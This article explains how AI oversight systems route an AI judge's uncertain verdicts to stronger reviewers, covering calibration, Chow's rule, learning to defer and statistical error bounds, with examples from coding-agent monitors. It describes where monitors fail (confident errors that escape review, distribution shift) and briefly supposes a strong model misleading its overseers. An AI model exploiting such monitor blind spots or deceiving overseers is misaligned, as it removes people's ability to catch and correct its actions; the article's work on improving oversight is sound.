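# Using a weak model's uncertainty to decide when to escalate in AI oversight

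## What it means for a weak judge to escalate

In AI oversight, escalation means that a cheap automated judge gives a first verdict on everything another AI model produces and passes the cases it is unsure about to a more expensive reviewer. The judge is usually a language model, and the reviewer is a stronger model or a person. The judge may have to decide whether an answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether it is safe to run a command proposed by a coding agent (a model that carries out programming work over many steps). When the judge is confident, its verdict stands without further review.

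People build such systems because AI models now produce more than experts can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many code changes, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The rate at which developers later undid changes stayed flat, so the study shows a shortage of attention but does not show that it caused harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if people review every action of an agent at the same depth, their workload grows in step with the number of actions, so a fixed staff can give less attention to each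 one.

Individual cases also get harder to check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that as models take on more difficult tasks, people find it harder to tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the research field that deals with both problems. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), its central challenge is to get a reliable signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the systems under supervision.

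### Where weak judges work, and why they are weak

A weak judge can escalate to a stronger one during the training of a language model. Developers have a grader score the model's answers and adjust the model towards the answers that score well, which can take a very large number of grades. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that grading a set of medical questions cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B. The strong graders were too expensive for training, so the researchers used them only to score the finished models. A compromise is to use the strong grader only some of the time. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score answers) to compare pairs of answers, and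 sent a pair to a slow reasoning judge only when the reward model's uncertainty passed a set level.

Escalation isn't always worth the trouble when a judge is grading for training. Plesner and colleagues found that models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the only grader scored, on average, one point below those trained with the best grader they tried, though very weak graders did harm training. A training run averages over many grades, so it can apparently tolerate a good deal of error. A monitor that has to stop one destructive command can't average out its mistakes in this way.

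Evaluation has the same cost problem. Language models have become the default judges of open-ended answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 as a judge with JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. GPT-6 cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, and JEV cost $0.044.

Systems that monitor deployed agents often use the first judge as a filter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast check that answers yes or no on each risky action its coding agent proposes. Only the actions it flags go on to a slower check with step-by-step reasoning. The design has no explicit confidence number, but an instruction to block when in doubt serves the same purpose. At OpenAI, according to IT Brief UK, a monitor reads the full conversations of coding agents that staff use internally, and people see only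 the interactions that look problematic.

The judge in such a system is often weaker than the model whose work it checks. A weaker judge is cheaper and faster, and a check that runs before every command has to be quick. Even with more money, a developer that has just trained the strongest model in existence has nothing stronger to check it with. And if the developer worries that this model might mislead its overseers, it has the same reason to distrust a second copy as the judge, so an older, less capable model may deserve more trust.

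### The terms

The *weak judge* is the cheaper or less capable model that gives the first verdict on every case. The *reviewer* is the stronger model or the person who decides the cases the weak judge sends up.

Each verdict comes with a *confidence*, a number (usually between 0 and 1) that should reflect how likely the verdict is to be right. Li and colleagues set this to the largest probability that the judge gave to any possible verdict. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on the same sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) tests several methods, including asking a model whether an answer is correct and comparing the probability of "yes" with that of "no".

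The system compares the confidence with a *threshold*. Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) writes the confidence on case x as g(x) and the threshold as τ. If g(x) ≥ τ, the system *accepts* the verdict, which then stands. If g(x) < τ, it *escalates* the case to the reviewer. A *cascade* is a chain of judges in which each sends the cases it is unsure about to the next. Fanconi and van der Schaar built one with a small model at the bottom, a larger one above it and a human expert at the top.

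Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The *escalation rate* is the share of all cases that go to the reviewer, though researchers more often report coverage, the share that do not. The *accepted-error rate*, also called selective risk, is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. A *confident error* is a wrong verdict whose confidence clears the threshold. A *shared error* is a case that both the weak judge and the reviewer get wrong.

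### Calibration and error ranking

There are two different ways for a confidence number to be good, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

*Calibration* is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge is perfectly calibrated, 80% of its verdicts with confidence 0.8 are right, and the same holds at every other level. To measure miscalibration, researchers usually group verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

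*Error ranking* is how well confidence places right verdicts above wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports values between 0.80 and 0.96 in tests of JEV and similar models.

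The table shows two invented judges. Each gives 10,000 verdicts, of which 1,000 are wrong.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 on 7,500 verdicts, 0.95 on 2,500 | 0.90 on all 10,000 |
| Actual accuracy at that confidence | 97.3% and 68% | 90% |
| Average calibration error | 8 points | 0 |
| Error ranking (AUROC) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Errors among 2,500 escalated cases | 800 | about 250 |

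Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on every case, so anyone who wants to escalate a quarter of its cases has to pick them at random. Judge A is badly overconfident on 2,500 verdicts, where its confidence is 0.95 but it is right only about two-thirds of the time. Most of its errors are in this lower-confidence group, though, so escalating every verdict below a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 catches them. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024), a paper on predicting how long patients survive, constructs the same contrast with medical models, one with perfect ranking but poor calibration and another with the reverse.

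Correcting Judge A's calibration would not help it choose which cases to escalate. If its 0.99 became 0.97 and its 0.95 became 0.68, its scores would be calibrated, but the same 2,500 cases would go to the reviewer. Rabanser and Papernot show that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted set unchanged at any given coverage. They also tested temperature scaling, the most common correction, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two possible answers. On image classifiers, it consistently improved calibration but left the quality of selection about the same. Averaging five independently trained networks helped selection more, because it changes which cases rank highest.

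One of the two properties can improve while the other gets worse. On 100 questions with four candidate answers each, Li and colleagues averaged JEV's probabilities over four orders of the candidates. This raised the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.854, but it also raised the average calibration error from 0.046 to 0.106.

Calibration still matters to anyone who wants to read a threshold straight off the scale. An operator who accepts everything at 0.95 or above, expecting at most 5% errors, would accept all of Judge A's verdicts and get 10%. The safer course is to choose the threshold on a *calibration set*, a sample of cases with known right answers, where one can count what each threshold lets through. (The name is unfortunate, since a calibration set is just as useful for a judge with bad calibration.)

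### The floor under the error count

With its threshold between the two levels, Judge A escalates 2,500 of the 10,000 cases, an escalation rate of 25%. Those cases contain 800 of its 1,000 errors. The system accepts the other 7,500 verdicts, of which 200 are wrong, so the accepted-error rate is 2.7%. These proportions are realistic, since Li and colleagues escalated 24.8% of 1,340 comparisons of chatbot answers and caught 82% of JEV's errors.

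Now suppose the reviewer errs on 8% of the escalated cases. That makes 200 wrong decisions out of 2,500. Some of them are shared errors that the reviewer failed to correct, and others may be cases that the judge had right and the reviewer spoiled; for the total it makes no difference. The whole system ends with 200 + 200 = 400 errors, or 4% of all cases, down from the 10% of the judge alone. In general, with escalation rate e, accepted-error rate a and reviewer error rate r,

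total error rate = (1 − e) × a + e × r.

Here that is 0.75 × 2.7% + 0.25 × 8%, or 2% + 2%.

Better review can only shrink the part of the sum that contains r. A reviewer who errs on 4% of escalated cases brings the total down to 300 errors, and a perfect reviewer brings it down to 200. The remaining 200 are confident errors that no reviewer sees, so spending more on stronger models or better-trained people for the review stage doesn't reduce them. An operator who studies the escalated cases can learn that the judge was wrong on 32% of them, but not how many of the other 7,500 verdicts were wrong.

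Raising the threshold reduces the number of errors that escape review, but it requires more review and works only as far as the confidence scale allows. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese answers to which JEV gave a confidence of 0.97 or more. Four of those errors were among the 728 answers whose confidence rounded to 1.00. A threshold on that scale cannot separate those four from the 724 correct answers, so it can catch them only by escalating everything. An operator would accept an error rate below 1% for many purposes, but whether it is low enough depends on how many verdicts the judge gives and how much harm one error does.

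### What the scheme needs

Escalation works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong, the reviewer is right where the judge is wrong, and the confidence threshold stays valid in use.

As the table shows, escalation depends on error ranking, meaning that the weak judge's confidence must tend to be lower when it is wrong than when it is right. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which compares ways of combining AI judges in medicine, states that routing selected cases to a specialist or a second judge works only if the first judge recognises which cases need it.

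Escalation can help even when the reviewer is less accurate than the judge overall, as long as the reviewer is more accurate on the escalated cases. Jain and colleagues recruited human raters who were less accurate than the AI fact-checker across the whole test set but more accurate on the cases where its confidence was low. The best rule would compare the judge and the reviewer case by case. But one cannot assume that the reviewer is better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Escalation also achieves nothing when the reviewer makes the same mistake as the judge. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 made 15 of the 75 errors that JEV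 made on a hard benchmark.

A threshold chosen on one set of cases may not suit another. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Li and colleagues had to escalate 90% of cases on hard problems in reasoning, mathematics and code, but none on ordinary comparisons of answers. If the cases met in use differ from those in the calibration set, which is called *distribution shift*, the judge can make well over the 200 confident errors in the example. The reviewer won't notice these errors, because they see only the cases the judge escalates.

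## The theory of the best escalation rule

The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the effort a review takes. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studied this problem for machines that read badly printed characters and could reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow considered two goals: the lowest expected loss when each outcome is assigned a loss, or the lowest error rate at a fixed rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the general relation between errors and rejections. Researchers call the optimal policy Chow's rule, and most later theory of escalation extends it.

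### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let L be the loss when a wrong verdict stands, c the cost of a review, e the probability that the reviewer is wrong, and p the probability that the weak judge's verdict is right. (In the formula for total error above, e was the escalation rate.)

If the system accepts the verdict, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it escalates, the expected cost is c + eL, since the operator pays for the review in any event and still suffers the loss when the reviewer gets it wrong. Accepting is no more expensive than escalating when (1 − p)L ≤ c + eL. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule:

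accept when p ≥ 1 − e − c/L.

Chow's original problem has a fixed cost for each rejected character and no second reader, which is equivalent to setting e = 0. If L = 100 and c = 2, the threshold with a perfect reviewer is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, where the expected loss from accepting the verdict equals the cost of a review. If the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.93. Accepting a verdict with p = 0.95 has an expected loss of 5. That verdict would therefore go to the perfect reviewer, where the expected total is 2, but not to the fallible one, where it is 2 + 5 = 7.

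The stakes often differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost c(x) that depends on the case x, so each case has its own threshold. Most research doesn't go this far. In a survey of the field, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, observe that the rejection cost may vary in reality but that the literature typically assumes a constant. Varying the loss while a review still costs 2 has a large effect:

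| Loss from a wrong verdict | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with a reviewer who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.948 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 0.9498 |

As the stakes rise, the confidence threshold for escalation approaches 1 if the reviewer is perfect, but it never exceeds 0.95 if the reviewer is right only 95% of the time. If the judge is 96% likely to be right about a case, escalating to that reviewer makes the expected outcome worse, however much is at stake. An operator who wants a higher threshold for the most dangerous cases needs a better reviewer for those cases.

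If e + c/L is above 0.5, no case is worth escalating, because a judge that picks the likelier of two verdicts is wrong with probability at most 0.5. Hendrickx and colleagues give the same limit for the rejection cost in the two-answer problem.

The loss from a mistake can also depend on which verdict the judge gives. For a monitor of a coding agent, wrongly passing a destructive command might mean a loss of 100, while wrongly blocking a harmless one means a loss of 5 from the delay. With a perfect reviewer and c = 2, the monitor should accept its "safe" verdicts when its confidence is at least 0.98 and its "dangerous" verdicts when it is at least 0.60. With a single threshold, the monitor would either pass too many dangerous commands or waste reviews on minor mistakes.

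*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the escalation decision depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold, so p doesn't have to be estimated precisely. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. This makes estimation easier, but when the weak model makes a confident error, its estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold.

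### Learning to defer

The cost formula treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give a medical example of why this can mislead. A model that detects skin cancer might be bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and pass them all to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model should also defer more readily on illnesses the doctor knows well.

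Madras and colleagues called their approach *learning to defer*. The training objective in the older approach, rejection learning, adds the same penalty for each case the model rejects. They replaced that constant with the reviewer's own loss on the case, so the model uses the reviewer's past decisions to learn when to defer. They proved that the two objectives are equivalent when the reviewer's loss is constant. In the formula above, a constant loss means a fixed e, which moves the threshold by the same amount for every case.

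*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) starts from the goal of minimising the number of errors the whole system makes. If reviews carry no penalty, the best policy escalates whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the judge to be right.

A neural network can't learn directly from this count. Training makes small changes to the network's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, but a small change usually flips no verdict, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. When a verdict does flip, the count jumps. Mozannar and Sontag note that their system loss is non-convex and computationally hard to optimise. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smoother substitute. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it, with enough data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same decisions as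 minimising the real loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer", and the system takes whichever option has the largest share. If s(y) is the share of the correct answer and s(d) the share of "defer", the loss on one training case is

−log s(y) − m × log s(d),

where m is 1 if the reviewer got the case right and 0 otherwise. Where the reviewer was wrong, this is ordinary classification training. Where the reviewer was right, the loss rewards both answering correctly and deferring.

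To see why minimizing the average loss leads to the right decision, suppose that a certain kind of command is safe with probability 0.8 and that the reviewer judges such commands correctly with probability 0.9. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to 0.8 for "safe", 0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.9 for "defer". These add up to 1.9, so the shares are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. "Defer" gets the largest share, which is the right decision because the reviewer is correct with probability 0.9, while answering "safe" is correct with probability 0.8.

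One could instead train the judge alone, train a second network to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compare the two confidences. Given unlimited data and flexible models, this also finds the best policy. But a judge with limited capacity will use some of it on cases that the reviewer will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a judge that can only separate answers with a straight line and two groups of cases, the larger of which the reviewer handles perfectly. A judge trained on both groups will probably learn a line that fits neither, while joint training lets it concentrate on the smaller group.

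They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with simulated reviewers who knew some of the classes perfectly and guessed on the others. Joint training beat the separate method by 1.01 percentage points on average. The gap was wider with little data. With 2,000 training images and a reviewer who knew five classes, the joint system was 70.12% accurate and the separate one 62.33%. The jointly trained judge also decided more of the images itself and was more accurate on them. They also tried a loss based on Madras and colleagues' approach, but that system learned never to defer, because the judge's loss on the training images fell to zero while the reviewer's stayed constant, so deferring never lowered the total loss.

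When Mozannar and Sontag used real people's labels of the images to simulate the reviewer, joint training reached 96.29% accuracy and the separate method reached 95.09%. However, the joint system escalated about 48% of cases, compared with about 21% for the separate one. They compared only accuracy, and an operator who pays for each review might prefer the separate system even though it is less accurate.

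A system with a low total error rate can also make far more errors on one group than another. In an experiment on detecting hate speech, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer with equal accuracy on both groups. The difference rose to 0.449 when the separate method combined the two.

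### The best rule for a fixed judge and reviewer

Joint training requires control over the judge. Many operators use models they can't retrain, or already have both models and only need to decide which cases to escalate. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derived the best rule for this situation.

Let p(x) be the probability that the judge is right on case x, and q(x) the probability that the reviewer is right. The best rule is to

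escalate when q(x) − p(x) > c/L.

In other words, a review is worth buying when it raises the chance of a right decision by more than its relative cost. (Jitkrittum and colleagues set the loss from an error to 1, so that c alone stands on the right.)

The proof takes a few lines. Start with a system that accepts everything. Its expected loss on case x is (1 − p(x))L. Escalating x replaces this with (1 − q(x))L + c, which changes the expected cost by

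(p(x) − q(x))L + c.

The total cost of any policy is therefore the cost of accepting everything plus the sum of these changes over the cases it escalates. Escalating one case doesn't affect the change from another, so the total is smallest when the policy escalates every case with a negative change and no others. The change is negative exactly when q(x) − p(x) > c/L.

If the reviewer's accuracy is the same everywhere, q(x) = 1 − e, and the condition becomes p(x) < 1 − e − c/L, which is the threshold derived earlier. The proof also shows that a wrong routing decision increases expected loss by the difference between the expected losses of escalating and accepting. This increase is small for cases near the boundary, but it is nearly L when the policy accepts a verdict that is almost certainly wrong and that the reviewer would almost certainly have corrected.

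Now suppose there are two cases and only enough time to review one of them.

| | Judge right | Reviewer right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Case B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

A system that ranks cases by the judge's confidence escalates A, because 0.60 is lower than 0.80. The expected number of right decisions is then 0.62 + 0.80 = 1.42, only 0.02 more than with no review. The best rule escalates B, for an expected 0.60 + 0.99 = 1.59. Even choosing the case by coin toss would do better than ranking by confidence, with an average of 1.505. Case A is hard for both the judge and the reviewer, while B contains an error that the reviewer is very good at finding.

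With L = 100 and c = 2, reviewing A saves an expected 2 and costs 2, so it breaks even. Reviewing B saves an expected 19. Different stakes can reverse the order. If L were 1,000 for A and still 100 for B, reviewing A would save 20, and A should go first. When the stakes vary, the rule should rank cases by L(x) × (q(x) − p(x)).

Ranking by the judge's confidence isn't always this bad. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that it does as well as the best rule at every escalation rate if p(x) and p(x) − q(x) put the cases in the same order. Roughly, whenever the judge's chance of being right rises from one case to another, the reviewer's must rise by less. A reviewer with constant accuracy meets this condition, and so does one whose chance rises from 0.90 to 0.95 as the judge's rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Review then gains 0.30 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, so it is better to escalate the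 case where the judge is less confident. Between A and B, the judge's chance rises by 0.20 and the reviewer's by 0.37, so the order reverses.

The condition seems plausible for a general-purpose reviewer that is much stronger than the judge. This may be why simple confidence thresholds often perform about as well as more complicated methods, a result that Jitkrittum and colleagues set out to explain.

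### Where the judge's confidence picks the wrong cases

Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three settings in which the condition can fail, and tested each with image classifiers.

The judge's confidence alone can be a poor guide to escalation when the reviewer is a specialist. In one experiment, the judge was a small network that classified all kinds of photographs. The reviewer was a larger network trained on every dog picture in the collection and a varying fraction of the other pictures. When that fraction was 100%, using the reviewer's confidence as well as the judge's improved accuracy little. At 4% and 2%, the judge's confidence alone sent the reviewer many pictures without dogs, which the reviewer classified poorly. Escalating on the difference between the two confidences gave significantly higher accuracy because it sent mostly pictures of dogs. In oversight, a reviewer who knows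 computer security but not medicine would create the same problem if the judge were least sure about medical answers.

Comparing the two confidences in this way requires a verdict from the reviewer on every case, which escalation is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the gain from review, using only the judge's output. They trained it on cases with known answers on which both models had already given verdicts. In one version, the target was 1 where only the reviewer was right, −1 where only the judge was right and 0 otherwise. The network takes little compute to run, and it beat plain confidence in the specialist setting, especially at low escalation rates.

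Labels can also be noisy. If the labels for some cases are close to random, the judge is right to be unsure about them, but the reviewer can't do any better. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. With ranking by confidence, much of the reviewing then went to those classes, where both models were at chance, while the learned rules could avoid escalating them. Something similar could happen with comparisons of chatbot answers. If people are evenly split over which of two answers is better, the judge's low confidence is correct and a review changes little.

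In their other setting, distribution shift, they trained both networks on many images of some classes and few of others, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and one of the learned rules could escalate those cases, while confidence alone did not. This shift is mild, because every class in the test had appeared in training. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. A typical classifier estimates how likely each answer is for a given input, but not how unusual the input is, so they conclude that it can reject ambiguous cases but needs a separate detector for novel ones.

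Learned rules have weaknesses of their own. In one version of the dog experiment, a rule with two small hidden layers fitted its training cases well and failed to carry over to new ones. If the reviewer's mistakes follow no pattern that the judge's output can reveal, the best available prediction of q(x) is its average, and the learned rule becomes an ordinary confidence threshold. The rule also sees nothing except the judge's probabilities. Two cases with identical probabilities get the same treatment, even if the judge is right about one and wrong about the other. (Routing by predicted disagreement between judge and reviewer has to draw on other information to separate them.)

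### Several reviewers and limited budgets

With more than one reviewer, the operator has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. The best choice is still the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the judge is right with probability 0.85, a stronger model with probability 0.90 for a fee of 1, and a person with probability 0.96 for a fee of 10. If an error costs 100, the expected cost is 15 for accepting the judge's answer, 1 + 10 = 11 for asking the stronger model, and 10 + 4 = 14 for asking the person, so the case should go to the stronger model. If an error costs 1,000, the expected costs are 150, 101 and 50, so the case should go to the person.

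Recent theory is mostly about how to learn this choice from data. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) studied surrogate losses for several reviewers, each with a separate cost, both when the judge and the routing are trained together and when the judge is fixed and only the routing is learned. The usual consistency guarantee assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, which is not true of any real network. Minimising their new losses is also guaranteed to find a router that makes no errors if the type of model being trained can represent one, which was not true of earlier losses for several reviewers.

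The premise is demanding for oversight. A router without errors can exist only if, on every case, the judge or at least one reviewer is right, so a single case that they all get wrong rules it out. Mao and colleagues also prove bounds that don't depend on this premise.

Adding reviewers can also disrupt training. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) examined losses that put answers and reviewers in one shared list, as Mozannar and Sontag's does. When that loss is extended to several reviewers, it gives a reward for each reviewer who was right. If six of eight were right on a case, the case gets seven times the weight it would in ordinary training. Cases that most reviewers get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects the borderline cases where the choice to escalate matters most. Even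 adding copies of a reviewer distorts the shares, although copies shouldn't change any decision.

One proposed fix rewards only the correct reviewer with the highest current score in each case. Montreuil and colleagues show that this pushes down the scores of the other correct reviewers. A small early lead can then become permanent, and a specialist who is valuable on a few rare cases may drop out. Their own loss estimates the probability of each answer in one part of the network and, separately, the probability that each reviewer is right, which are the quantities the best rule compares. In their experiments, it was the only method that kept rare specialists, beat a classifier working alone on all three real datasets, and remained stable as they added reviewers.

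Chow's second goal of 1957, the fewest errors at a fixed rejection rate, suits a team that can review only a fixed share of cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, each such limit corresponds to some value of c in the best rule. If all the cases are available at once, the operator can rank them by expected gain and work down the list until time runs out. If they arrive one by one, the operator has to set c in advance so that about the right number of cases have an expected gain above it. That value becomes wrong when the mix of cases changes. The formulas also assume that c and e stay constant however many cases arrive, which is unrealistic when queues form and reviewers tire.

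Learning a deferral rule also requires reviewers' verdicts on many training cases, including cases the finished system would never send them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports a way to train good deferral rules with substantially fewer of these verdicts.

A system can also keep learning while it operates. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), Montreuil and colleagues let a system pay a fee for an expert's numerical forecast and correct it before use. If a weather model always forecasts too high, its answer may be worth the fee only after the system subtracts the usual error. The system has to buy answers to learn the correction, and poor early results can make it stop buying too soon. The method therefore takes into account that its corrections are still improving. On four data streams, its total cost, including fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used the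 answers uncorrected.

This could apply to graders whose scores are consistently too harsh. But in that setup the true outcome becomes known after every round, whether or not the system requested an answer. In oversight, accepting a verdict usually doesn't reveal whether it was correct.

### The probabilities the rules need

All these results assume that the best rule can use p(x) and q(x), the true probabilities of being right. If a judge is confidently wrong, its stated confidence does not give p(x).

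A judge might give a verdict a confidence of 0.99 when verdicts of this kind are right only 40% of the time and the reviewer would be right 95% of the time. The system accepts the verdict because, going by the stated confidence, a review would lower the chance of a right decision by 0.04, when it would actually raise that chance by 0.55. With L = 100 and c = 2, the expected loss from accepting the verdict is 53 higher than from escalating it. This may be the most valuable case in the stream to review, but a system that applies the optimal formula to the judge's stated confidence ranks it near the bottom.

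Wrong probabilities also lead to wrong estimates of how many errors get through. Chow's 1970 paper shows that one can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. The calculation needs no labelled cases because it assumes the probabilities are correct, so that 1% of the verdicts at 0.99 are wrong, 2% of those at 0.98, and so on. For Judge A in the earlier table, it would predict 200 errors instead of the actual 1,000.

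*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer and reported better results on remote-sensing data. Hendrickx and colleagues also advise against applying Chow's rule to estimated confidences, and prefer to set the threshold from measured rates of right and wrong answers. Separate thresholds help when confidence is more reliable for some kinds of case than for others, but each needs enough labelled cases to set it.

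When a model's confidence is unreliable, raising the threshold can make the accepted verdicts less accurate. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that the accuracy of accepted verdicts never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the verdicts above it taken together. Suppose that 100 verdicts have confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 and 90 of them are right, while another 100 have higher confidence and only 85 are right. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 then lowers the accuracy of accepted verdicts from 87.5% to 85%. Doku recommends checking for such bands on held-out data before using a threshold.

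It is also unclear what the "true probability" of being right means for a single case. If a command is either destructive or harmless, with no chance involved, then the judge's verdict on it is either right or wrong. That makes p(x) 1 or 0, so finding p(x) would amount to finding the correct answer. An operator can hope to measure how often the judge is right among cases that look alike on the available information, such as all those with the same confidence. The best rule given that information may still accept many wrong verdicts.

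Those errors are worth finding only if they cost more than the reviews needed to find them. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, four of JEV's 728 most confident Portuguese answers were wrong. If an error costs 100 and a perfect review costs 2, checking all 728 would cost 1,456 and save 400, so the operator should accept the four errors. If an error costs 1,000, the same reviews would save 4,000, so the operator should check all 728.

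## Statistical guarantees on accepted judgements

An operator can prove an upper limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts without trusting the judge's stated probabilities. The method uses confidence only to rank cases, then counts how many of the accepted verdicts on a calibration set are wrong. The limit applies to accepted cases on average, and holds only while new cases resemble the calibration set.

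### Risk and coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used coverage and risk (the accepted-error rate) to describe a classifier that may abstain. Each way of choosing what to accept gives one pair of values, and they asked which pairs a learning method can guarantee for any distribution of cases. The pairs range from ordinary classification, which accepts everything, to a classifier that never errs on what it accepts.

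Zero error on accepted cases is possible if the right answers follow one rule from a known, finite list. The method discards every rule that gets a training case wrong, then accepts a new case only if all the remaining rules agree on it. The true rule is never discarded, so a unanimous answer can't be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other zero-error method accepts more cases, and that the share of cases rejected shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number m of training cases grows. If the list is infinite, the coverage guarantee can disappear. Even for classifiers that separate two answers with a straight line, some distributions of cases force any zero-error method to reject everything.

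The best zero-error method accepts a judgement only when all the candidate rules that fit the training data agree on it. A confidence threshold is not enough, because a single judge can be confident even when another rule that fits the data equally well would give the opposite verdict. The zero-error guarantee requires a known list of candidates that includes a perfect rule. Such a list is rarely available in oversight, so practical methods allow some errors and try to prove a limit on them.

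### From a count of errors to a bound

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to guarantee a limit on the error rate among accepted judgements, for any existing classifier with any confidence score. The operator picks a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

Take one threshold, fixed in advance. Run the judge on the calibration set, keep the n cases whose confidence clears the threshold, and count the k wrong verdicts among them. The observed rate k/n may be low by luck. The exact binomial bound allows for this by finding the error rate b at which a count of k or fewer would have probability δ:

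Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If the true rate were above b, so few errors would be a rarer event than δ.

With 300 accepted cases and no errors, the sum has one term, so the equation for 95% confidence is (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives b = 0.99%. One error raises the bound to 1.57%, three errors to 2.56% and five to 3.47%. Three hundred cases without an error are therefore only just enough to certify an error rate of at most 1%. A target of 0.1% requires 2,995 accepted cases without an error, and 0.01% requires almost 30,000.

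The operator usually wants the lowest threshold that meets the target, which means trying several, and each try is another chance to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeated halving, which takes about log₂ m tries for a calibration set of m cases, and they divide δ by that number. With 1,000 calibration cases, each of the ten tries must pass at 99.5% confidence for the whole search to have 95% confidence. The upper bound on the error rate for 300 cases without an error then rises from 0.99% to 1.75%.

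*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this penalty. The operator lists the thresholds in advance, starts with the highest and moves down until one fails. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this method to model judges. Here is an invented example with 1,000 calibration cases, a target of 2% and 95% confidence:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
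|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 160 | 0 | 0% | 1.85% | pass |
| 0.98 | 300 | 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | pass |
| 0.97 | 420 | 3 | 0.71% | 1.84% | pass |
| 0.96 | 520 | 7 | 1.35% | 2.51% | fail |

The system uses a threshold of 0.97 and escalates 58% of cases. At 0.96, the observed error rate is still below the target, but 520 cases are too few to rule out a true error rate above 2%.

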